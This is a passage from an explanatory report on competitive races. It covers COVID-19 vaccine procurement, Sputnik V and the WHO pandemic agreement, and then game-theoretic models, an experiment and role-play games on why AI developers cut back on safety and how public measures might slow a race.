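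The estimate in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to measuring the harm from competition, because it keeps the total supply of doses fixed and changes only who receives them. The other models include extra doses, which would have needed a source.

Sharing a fixed supply equally saves twice as many lives as adding doses to reach 40 percent coverage in every country, probably partly because of timing. To model the added doses, Watson and colleagues multiplied each country's actual vaccinations by a constant, so countries that actually started late also start late in the model. Equal sharing gets vaccine to poor countries early in 2021, before many of them had their worst waves. Gozzi and colleagues found that Morocco could have avoided half its deaths by starting about two months sooner with the same number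 of doses.

All these figures are uncertain. Watson and colleagues cite a WHO estimate that 40 percent of the world's deaths in 2020 went unregistered, so the models rely partly on other models' estimates of deaths. Moore and colleagues consider only the supply of vaccine. Some countries would have struggled to use more doses, especially of the mRNA vaccines that had to stay very cold, so fewer lives would have been saved than they estimate.

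Sharing would also have increased deaths in the countries that gave doses away. In the model by Moore and colleagues, equal sharing reduces deaths in low-income countries by 39 percent and raises them in high-income countries by 22 percent. If the world's oldest people are vaccinated first, wherever they live, the reduction is 30 percent and the increase is 16 percent. Rich countries could have offset the increase by keeping restrictions such as limits on gatherings for longer. When the model includes these longer restrictions, the world's death rate over the two years falls from 133 to 84 per 100,000, but much of that improvement depends on the assumption, which is little more than a guess, that fewer infections would have kept the Delta variant from emerging.

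*Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* calculates that rich countries avoided $28 in economic losses for every dollar they spent on vaccinating poorer countries. However, all the rich countries share that $28, whichever of them spends the dollar. If each gains in proportion to the size of its economy, a country with a quarter of the rich world's output gets back $7 for its dollar, while a country with 2 percent gets 56 cents. It was therefore in a large country's interest to pay even if no other country did, but a small one had a reason to leave it to the others. The calculation also counts only money. In early 2021 vaccine was scarce, so sharing it meant telling elderly people at home to wait, which no government wanted to do.

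### Sputnik V

Russia's Sputnik V shows how competition between countries can affect testing. President Putin announced the vaccine's approval on 11 August 2020, before its phase 3 trial had begun. Researchers had tested it in two trials with 38 participants each, and they did not publish the results until 4 September, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies*.

National prestige was clearly a motive. Russia named the vaccine Sputnik V after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, beating the United States into space. Russia also had a serious epidemic and good reason to want a vaccine soon, but so did every country that waited for phase 3 results. The important difference was that Russia had no independent body that could refuse approval. The health ministry approved the vaccine, and the institute that developed it belonged to the same ministry. The US president also wanted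 a vaccine quickly, but the FDA could refuse to approve one.

Approving Sputnik V early brought Russia customers. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* notes reports of orders for a billion doses within days of the approval. On 11 November, two days after Pfizer reported that its vaccine was more than 90 percent effective, Sputnik V's developers announced that theirs was 92 percent effective. Pfizer's early result was based on 94 cases of COVID-19, and Sputnik V's on 20.

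Fuller results from the phase 3 trial came in February 2021. Three-quarters of the 21,977 participants received the vaccine, which was 91.6 percent effective in the trial, according to *Mix-and-Match COVID-19 Vaccinations (Heterologous Boost)*. Serious medical problems were slightly less common in the vaccine group (45 of 16,501 people) than in the placebo group (23 of 5,476), and the trial's independent monitors attributed none of them to the vaccine.

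Some outside scientists doubted these figures. Some had already noticed suspiciously repetitive numbers in the paper on the early trials, as *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes. In May 2021 Enrico Bucci and other scientists wrote to *The Lancet*, which had published both the early and the phase 3 results, that some of the phase 3 numbers were inconsistent and that the developers had changed what the trial was measuring. The developers blamed typing errors and said regulators had seen the data, but they did not release individual participants' records.

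About 70 countries authorised Sputnik V. The European Union's regulator started a review in March 2021 but never reached a decision. WHO suspended its assessment that September after inspectors found faults at a Russian factory, so COVAX could not buy the vaccine.

Sputnik V probably worked. A study of Hungary's health records found it 86 percent effective against infection, compared with 83 percent for Pfizer's vaccine, although different kinds of people may have received the two. That does not justify approving it in August 2020, when tests on 76 volunteers could not have shown whether it prevented disease. The early approval may also have reduced the vaccine's benefit to Russia by making people less willing to take it. In a poll early in 2021, about six in ten Russians said they were unwilling, though distrust of the authorities was common before the pandemic.

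Other countries did not lower their standards in response. The nine companies' pledge and the FDA's requirements both came after Putin's announcement. Russia's haste put little pressure on companies whose main customers would not accept a vaccine approved that way.

### What the competition added

Large orders from rich countries also helped to create a worldwide industry. Dozens of companies at nearly 100 sites helped make six vaccines, according to a database that Bown compiled with Thomas Bollyky. AstraZeneca used about 20 plants around the world. Together, the Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines made by the end of 2021 were enough for roughly 3 billion people.

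The American claim on doses made in the United States had a useful side effect. Companies did not know when they could export from the country, so they built separate supply chains elsewhere, and more places became able to make vaccine. By the end of 2021, European factories had made over 2.5 billion doses and Indian factories 1.6 billion. American factories had made 1 billion, although they had been the first outside China to reach 100 million. Bown points out that the American plants stayed smaller and may have missed some of the savings that come with experience.

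Poorer countries also gained from having several vaccines. *Which roads lead to access?* found that Pfizer had committed 67 percent of its doses to high-income countries and Moderna 80 percent. AstraZeneca had committed only 19 percent to them and more than half to poorer countries, mostly India. Most of the world would have waited much longer if Pfizer and Moderna, the two fastest companies, had been the only ones to finish. A vaccine that came third or fourth was still very useful, which made the race less dangerous.

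Competition to develop vaccines was mostly useful, but competition for the first doses was mostly harmful. Manufacturers could not quickly make many more doses in early 2021, so an extra dose for one country meant one fewer for another. Governments could have reduced this harm while keeping the benefits of competition by making their orders depend on new manufacturing capacity and giving up doses they no longer needed.

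Bown thinks the United States had a chance to do this in early 2021, when it knew that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines worked. The companies had little reason to build enough capacity for the whole world by themselves, since the factories would stand idle once the pandemic ended. In July the government bought 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX at $7 each, but the contract did not appear to require Pfizer to expand production, so the order joined the queue for existing supply. In November the United States let the African Union take its place in Moderna's queue, when it already had plenty of doses for Americans.

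A larger effort was difficult because materials were short and voters might have objected to paying for more factories for companies already making enormous profits. Bown and Bollyky proposed an agreement under which countries would subsidise vaccine makers and their suppliers together, but governments did not adopt it.

### The pandemic agreement

WHO's members adopted a legally binding pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025. Under its main provision on sharing, participating manufacturers would give WHO quick access to 20 percent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices.

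If it worked, a 20 percent share could have provided more than 1.8 billion of the over 9 billion vaccine doses the world used by the end of 2021, nearly twice what COVAX delivered. The share would also apply from the start of production. American factories had supplied 103 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines by the end of February 2021, and a fifth of those would have covered about 10 million health workers in countries that had almost no vaccine.

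The provision cannot take effect until countries agree on an annex that sets out how they will share dangerous viruses and the products developed from them. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. The main disagreement, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), is over whether companies must sign a contract with WHO before they can use samples or genetic data. Poorer countries want this requirement. Rich countries accept the 20 percent but want the data to stay open, because restrictions could slow research when speed matters most. Open data let companies start work on COVID-19 vaccines immediately.

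A country with a new virus can bargain with companies that need the virus's genetic sequence, but once it shares the sequence, it has to rely on their promises. James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and requiring a contract before a company can sell the resulting product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, another campaign group, objects that a company approached years later can refuse. Love's plan could still work if enough large markets made the contract a condition of sale, but rich countries would have to enforce it against their own suppliers during an emergency.

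An advance contract does not guarantee delivery. The Serum Institute had a contract with COVAX in 2021, but the doses stayed in India. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, countries should keep emergency trade restrictions proportionate and temporary, but they may still impose them.

The latest round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators plan three more rounds between January and March, and the goal is still May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can start considering ratification only after they adopt the annex, according to Hindustan Times's *WHO chief seeks early adoption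 of pathogen access system* (2026), and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to come into force.

The United States, home of Pfizer and Moderna, has left WHO and is not taking part in the talks. Instead, it is making separate deals in which countries supply data on new viruses in return for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA that these deals could undermine the shared system. A country that has already promised its data to the United States has less to bargain with in the WHO talks, and the WHO agreement would not oblige the American government to allow vaccine exports.

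## Why competitors cut back on safety

Vaccine companies could not get ahead by testing less, because a regulator had to accept their results before they could sell anything. Where nobody makes that check, a competitor may save months by doing less safety work. Game theorists have modelled when competitors benefit from this, mostly with AI in mind. They disagree on some practical questions, such as whether it is safer for competitors to know how far ahead their rivals are.

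### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Only the winner's AI matters. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum.
- *µ* is that maximum. When it is large, skill counts for more than taking risks.
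- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it is just as happy for a rival to succeed, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, where *c* is its capability and *s* is its level of safety, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

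Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

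$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With only two teams, both choose complete safety.

### Knowing where rivals stand

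If two teams each know their own capability but not the other's, with an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A strong team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8, while a weak one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weak team seldom wins, so lowering its safety seldom harms it but still improves its chances of winning. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is one in three.

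If every team knows everything, the danger depends on Δ, the gap between the two best teams. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own to *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from losing, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. A leader with a gap of 1 or more can choose complete safety.

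The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger *µ*. More information or more teams can make it safer or more dangerous. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* is also 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when each knows only its own capability and 67 percent when each also knows the other's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks.

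In this model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. Knowing about rivals' progress therefore helps a team work out how much safety to give up, but cannot help it enforce an agreement. Because the model leaves out enforcement, it is weak grounds for concluding that AI companies should hide their progress from one another.

### When safety sells

In the formula *c* − *s*, safety is only a handicap. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that teams would need at least some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. Customers may also prefer a product they trust.

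Suppose, in the model, that customers' preference for safe products offsets half of the competitive disadvantage of safety. A team's score then becomes *c* − 0.5*s*, and the equilibrium level of safety doubles. With five teams, the chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. If the preference offset 60 percent of the disadvantage, all five teams would choose complete safety.

Safety can have a large effect as a selling point, but only when customers can see it and care about it. A chatbot that insults its users, for example, will lose them. Customers have less reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers, and they can hardly judge the tests a company runs before releasing a system.

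### Short races and long ones

Sometimes going faster is worth the risk, and a safety rule would only delay something useful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to try to separate these cases from the rest. In its model, developers tend to copy whatever behaviour earns more.

In their model, safe developers need *W* rounds to finish the race. Each round brings a benefit *b*, which rivals share, with most going to the faster one if their speeds differ. Whoever finishes first wins a prize *B*. Safety costs *c* per round. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves *v* times as fast, but one that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. The model can also include an inspector who sometimes catches unsafe developers and takes away their earnings for that round.

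The length of the race determines whether the prize or the regular income matters more. If the prize is 10,000 and the regular income is 4 per round, the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds. In a race of a million rounds, it is worth 0.01 per round, and hardly anyone would take risks for it.

In a short race, the regular income can be ignored. Call what each of two safe developers earns per round 1. Two unsafe developers get to the prize *v* times as quickly but keep it with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns *v*(1 − *p*). Both therefore do better with safety if

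$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so it earns 2*v*(1 − *p*) and the safe one earns nothing. Safe behaviour spreads only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 1 to be greater than 3*v*(1 − *p*), or

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent. The table shows one case below both limits, one between them and one above both.

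| Risk of a setback | Each of two safe developers earns | Each of two unsafe developers earns | An unsafe developer earns against a safe one | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Unsafe | Costs each developer 0.2 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Unsafe | Gains each developer 0.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safe | Little or none |

A safety rule is useful in the middle range, where developers would all prefer to be safe but drift into being unsafe. At 20 percent the rule blocks useful innovation, and at 90 percent developers are careful without it.

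However, these sums include only the developers' earnings. Han and colleagues also examined setbacks that hurt other developers in the race, and found the same limits. But the rule in the first row would be worth having if unsafe development at a 20 percent risk did more than 0.2 of harm per developer to people outside the race.

In long races, whether developers do better with safety depends on their regular income. With the earlier payoffs, two safe developers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn 2. Without an inspector, both do better with safety only when the risk is above 50 percent. But safe behaviour also spreads more easily in long races. At a risk of 60 percent and a one in ten chance of being caught in each round, Han and colleagues found that unsafe developers took over in short races and safe ones in long races.

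Developers have less reason to cut back on safety in a long race, partly because they have time to respond to a rival. A developer can start safely and then copy whatever its rival did in the previous round. If the rival is unsafe, the developer falls half a step behind in the first round. In a short race it never catches up and loses the whole prize, but in a long race it loses only a little income. In some long races, developers are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues would encourage them to take more risks.

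### Racing without a finishing line

The idea of a prize for finishing first fits poorly with a business in which companies release a better product every few months, and there may be no race if there is no finishing line. Fudenberg and Koh test this idea with a model in which two firms can go on developing forever.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* below 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more capable firm passes this threshold. In the simplest version of the model, the disaster then occurs at a constant rate *λ* per year.

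When both firms develop at full speed, each firm's own work makes its profits grow at a rate *α*, and its rival's work makes them shrink at a smaller rate *β*. If both race instead of pacing themselves to the safety threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). They prefer racing if the danger is smaller than this gain.

Suppose *α* is 60 percent a year, *β* is 40 percent and safety advances at half the firms' top speed (these numbers are invented). There are then three possibilities:

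- If the danger is below 10 percent a year, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between 10 and 30 percent, either can last. Both firms would be better off pacing themselves, but if one expects the other to race whatever happens, it will race too.
- Above 30 percent, permanent racing is no longer stable. A firm that is ahead can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, and this is worth more to it than the part of its lead that it gives up.

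The upper limit, (1 − *g*)*α*, is higher than the lower limit because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival keeps going. Even when the danger is high, restraint depends on the starting point. If safety has fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Better safety research makes restraint easier in this model. When safety advances quickly, a firm that keeps pace with it loses little growth, so it has less to gain from racing. If the threshold advances at 80 percent of the firms' top speed instead of 50 percent, the limits fall from 10 and 30 percent to 4 and 12 percent.

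Restraint between the two limits depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up, so hidden capabilities weaken it. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest delay between development and release at which restraint can still hold. With the numbers above and profits discounted at 25 percent a year, that delay is about 3.6 years when the danger is 20 percent a year. At 12 percent a year, where the firms have less to lose, it is only about eight months.

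This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous, but firms in the newer model can respond to each other. If a rival would soon notice and speed up too, cheating brings only a short advantage. Real companies constantly revise their plans, so the newer model is a better guide to whether they should be open about their progress. The older model is still a useful warning about a final sprint, when there is no time to respond.

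An advantage from being ahead is therefore enough to cause a race, even without a final prize. Gan, whose calibrated model does include a prize, likewise attributes most of the extra speed to competition for it. But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't do safety research themselves, so the model explains why companies develop too fast but explains little about why they might skip a test.

### An experiment on falling behind

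All these models rest on assumptions about how competitors behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved in a version of the race that Han and colleagues modelled. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a technology company racing against one other participant.

In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. If only one player chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points for the round and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

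However, a winner could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who were always safe would expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would expect 61 each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

From the second round on, people still chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before collecting the data, the experimenters had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but there was practically no difference. They had also predicted that attitudes to gambling would influence these choices, but found no significant effect. They added the 10 percent group later. It differed from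 the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant.

After these predictions failed, the experimenters looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to be unsafe when their opponents had just been unsafe. The odds of a player being unsafe were then 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to between 65 and 70 percent. But in the type of analysis the experimenters had planned beforehand, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result was borderline. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others, rather than players copying their opponents.

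The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind makes people take risks, is weaker still and suggestive at best. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The result was just significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in two others (*p* = 0.113 and 0.064). After a player's own unsafe choice, players who were ahead tended to be more unsafe, though that may only be because unsafe players move ahead faster.

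The experiment also cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking, because everyone had a rival. Players without a rival might have taken just as many risks for the same money. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while much of the worry about AI concerns harm to others. The results do suggest that increasing the harm careless competitors bring on themselves may change their behaviour less than the models predict.

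### Role-playing the race

Role-play can include more of the real world, such as spies, elections and wars. In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and technology companies trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

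Companies in the games usually ended up racing. They often stressed safety to governments but gave it low priority internally, which suggests one limit to safety as a selling point. American companies tended to side with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

Play differed in some ways from the simple models. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. Players constantly stole one another's AI models and research secrets, so a lead was hard to keep. Cutting off the supply of chips slowed development but did not stop it, and it made conflict more likely.

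Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, by nationalising companies or forming a partnership with them. Even then, players found it hard to trust one another and often deceived each other. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators became more worried about war between the competing countries, and came to think a good agreement would have to guarantee each side's independence.

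Role-play is good at revealing weaknesses in a plan and moves that nobody had thought of. For example, a negotiator who has watched an agreement collapse because of a theft will want better security in the next one. But role-play cannot show how likely such events are. The designers decided who could play and what players could do, built the game around race-like conditions, and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The findings are also based on what facilitators recalled as recurring when asked in a structured interview, so the 43 games are not 43 independent observations of how governments behave.

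### Talk of a race

People who believe they are in a race may act as though they are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) among those who argue that describing AI development as a race may undermine cooperation on responsible AI.

Hostile talk could make a race more dangerous by raising enmity. In the earlier example with two teams that each know only their own capability, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 19 to 33 percent. Talk could also change what firms expect of each other. In the model with the rising safety threshold, these expectations decide the outcome when the danger is between the two limits, since both racing and restraint can last there. Below the lower limit, friendlier language would not stop the firms from racing, because racing would still be in their interest.

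Neither the experiment nor the role-playing games can measure the effect of calling the situation a race. The experimenters told every participant that they were in a race for "technological supremacy", and Intelligence Rising also presents its players with a race. A simple test would be to give half the pairs the same choices and payoffs but describe the task as two companies developing products side by side.

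## Which public measures slow a race and which speed it up

A government can change features of a race such as the size of the prize, the number of competitors and the price of what they need. The game between two firms showed the direction of some of these effects, but its payoffs were invented. In a working paper from November 2026, Gan tries to estimate how large the effects might be for AI. The inputs are assumed, so the results are worked examples rather than forecasts.

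### The takeoff model

The model follows several frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, through a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI can do all the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, between serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Racing labs devote 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. The safety share is fixed, so a lab chooses only how to split the rest. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles the pace of that research. A lab that halves its capability research share to 25 percent therefore finishes only four months later.

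Using a capable AI creates some danger every month, and training a more capable one creates more danger with each step up in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both. After a year of research, the danger at every later level of capability is 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of a catastrophe is then

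$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

so an *H* of 0.12 means a chance of 11 percent, and an *H* of 1.39 means 75 percent.

Slowing down lowers *H* because a lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also raises *H* because the lab spends longer at each level. Gan calls the net reduction in *H* from one more month of delay the value of a month, so a reduction of 0.01 is a value of 1 percentage point. At the racing pace, a month's extra knowledge lowers *H* by 10.8 percentage points and the extra exposure raises it by 2.6, a net value of about 8.3 points after rounding. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only add exposure and so raise *H*.

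If no catastrophe happens, each lab ends up with a business worth 1, and one lab also wins a prize worth 3. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing. Arriving early raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three, when all three labs are level, to 55 percent when it is one year ahead of both rivals.

### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Suppose one of three labs that are level in a race considers finishing a month later. It expects to earn 2 in total, with 1 from its business and 1 from a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 3. It discounts later income by 3 percent a year, so the delay costs it 0.25 percent of that total. The delay also lowers its chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points, which costs it 0.05, or another 2.5 percent. Altogether, the month costs the lab 2.75 percent of its expected earnings.

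In return, the lab makes the world a little safer, but its own research causes only a third of the total danger. A delay by one lab removes a third as much hazard as the same delay by all three. The lab therefore accepts the month only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle. In general, a lab accepts the delay if

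$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where *V* is the value of a month, *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to earn. Here *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25 percent, *κ* is 7.5 percent and *π* is one half.

The 8.3 percent hurdle combines 0.25 percent for discounting, 0.5 percent for the hazard externality and 7.5 percent for the contest. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so none loses ground. The rule also takes account of the danger at every lab, which leaves only the 0.25 percent for discounting. If a lottery decided who got the prize, moving faster would not improve a lab's chances, but each lab would still ignore two-thirds of the danger, so the hurdle would be 0.75 percent.

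As labs slow down, each extra month of delay reduces the hazard by less than the month before. They stop slowing down when the value of another month's delay falls to the minimum they require to accept it.

| Three labs | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each lab counts all the danger it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
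| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

After 69 months of doubling, a lab has nearly 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, so even a research share of 0.06 percent gives it more than three times the compute a racing lab used for research at the start. The result therefore depends on labs continuing to add chips at the same rate for almost six years.

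A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points by removing both the contest between labs and each lab's disregard for part of the danger it creates. The contest's share of that reduction depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of the total. If each lab already counts all the danger it creates, the risk is down to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the total. The average over both orders is 65 percent. The two causes multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

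### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75 percent is a judgment by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026, gives the figure "for the sake of example" and stresses how uncertain it is. The same example includes the 18 months, the three companies, and a guess that strict limits on risk could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would have the same effect as those limits, and uses the guess to work out how much safety research achieves.

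Gan treats a 75 percent risk as the top of a range and repeats the calculation with 25 percent. A common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points when the risk starts at 75 percent. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. The contest accounts for 44 percent of the reduction in risk on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

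This change comes mainly from how Gan sets the strength of the contest. Nobody measured how much a head start helps an AI company. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then picks the contest strength that makes this their best choice. When the risk is lower, a weaker contest is enough to make labs go that fast. At a 75 percent risk, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, while at 25 percent the same formulas imply a multiplier of only about 1.1.

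The calculated strength of the contest therefore depends largely on the assumed danger and pace. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past the 50 percent share, so no contest is needed to explain the pace. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, although a risk estimate that assumes full speed should be higher than a general one. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength makes 50 percent the labs' best choice, and at the original strength they race as fast as they can.

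A common rule leads to a slower and safer takeoff in all the cases Gan reports, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the numbers. The 69-month figure is the pace that earns the labs the most as a group. It is not a recommendation, because it leaves out both the people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would kill and those who would benefit from better AI sooner.

### Larger prizes and split orders

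If the prize triples and nothing else changes, labs put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows. The takeoff period shrinks to 14.6 months and the risk rises to 81 percent. If the prize falls to a third of its size, research falls to about 8 percent of compute and the risk to 49 percent. A large government contract for whichever lab finished first would increase the prize and therefore the risk.

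Gan does not model orders split among several firms, such as those of Operation Warp Speed, but one can infer their effect from the hurdle formula. Suppose a government took half the winner's prize and shared it equally among the three labs. The prize would fall from 3 to 1.5, and each lab's assured business would rise from 1 to 1.5. The total would stay at 6, but the prize's share of it would fall from a half to a quarter, and the hurdle would fall from 8.3 to 4.5 percent.

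Gan does report a case with the same 4.5 percent hurdle, in which the contest is half as decisive as in the baseline. Labs then put 8 percent of their compute into research, the takeoff period lasts 29.4 months and the risk is 49 percent. The formula multiplies the contest's strength by the prize's share, so splitting half the prize should have the same effect as halving the contest's strength.

In practice, a government controls only its own purchases. If those purchases make up a tenth of the prize, dividing them equally among the labs lowers the hurdle only to 7.5 percent. The government could instead leave the prize unchanged and place new orders with every lab, but to halve the prize's share it would have to spend as much as the whole industry stands to earn. It must also pay at the end, because a grant paid at the start does not affect a lab's choice of pace.

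Split orders are therefore most promising where the government is the main customer, as it was for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. They have much less effect where the reward for winning comes mostly from private customers.

### Paying for safety research

More safety research makes AI safer, but it also makes speed less dangerous, so labs have less reason to hold back. Gan tests this by raising the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent. Racing labs respond by raising the share for other research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

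More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research yielded 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 percent if labs kept their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. In the cases Gan tries, this faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement.

The model probably exaggerates how much labs speed up in response. In the model, labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they can divert compute from customers without losing revenue. A real company would lose revenue and might well speed up less. Even in the model, safety research is worth funding, because the labs' speeding up cancels only part of its benefit.

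In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, better safety research makes restraint easier because it raises the maximum speed at which development is completely safe. Gan's model has no completely safe speed, because every advance adds some danger. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a lab can tell how much capability its safety methods can handle.

Gan applies these results to the voluntary White House Accord. In the model, the Accord does not slow the race because each company still gains as much from speeding up. If the Accord's safety audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk would be 53.6 percent, as above. A law requiring the same audits would still leave each lab to choose its own speed. However, the model does not cover how well auditors might spot a dangerous system and stop its release, which could be their most useful contribution.

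### The price of compute

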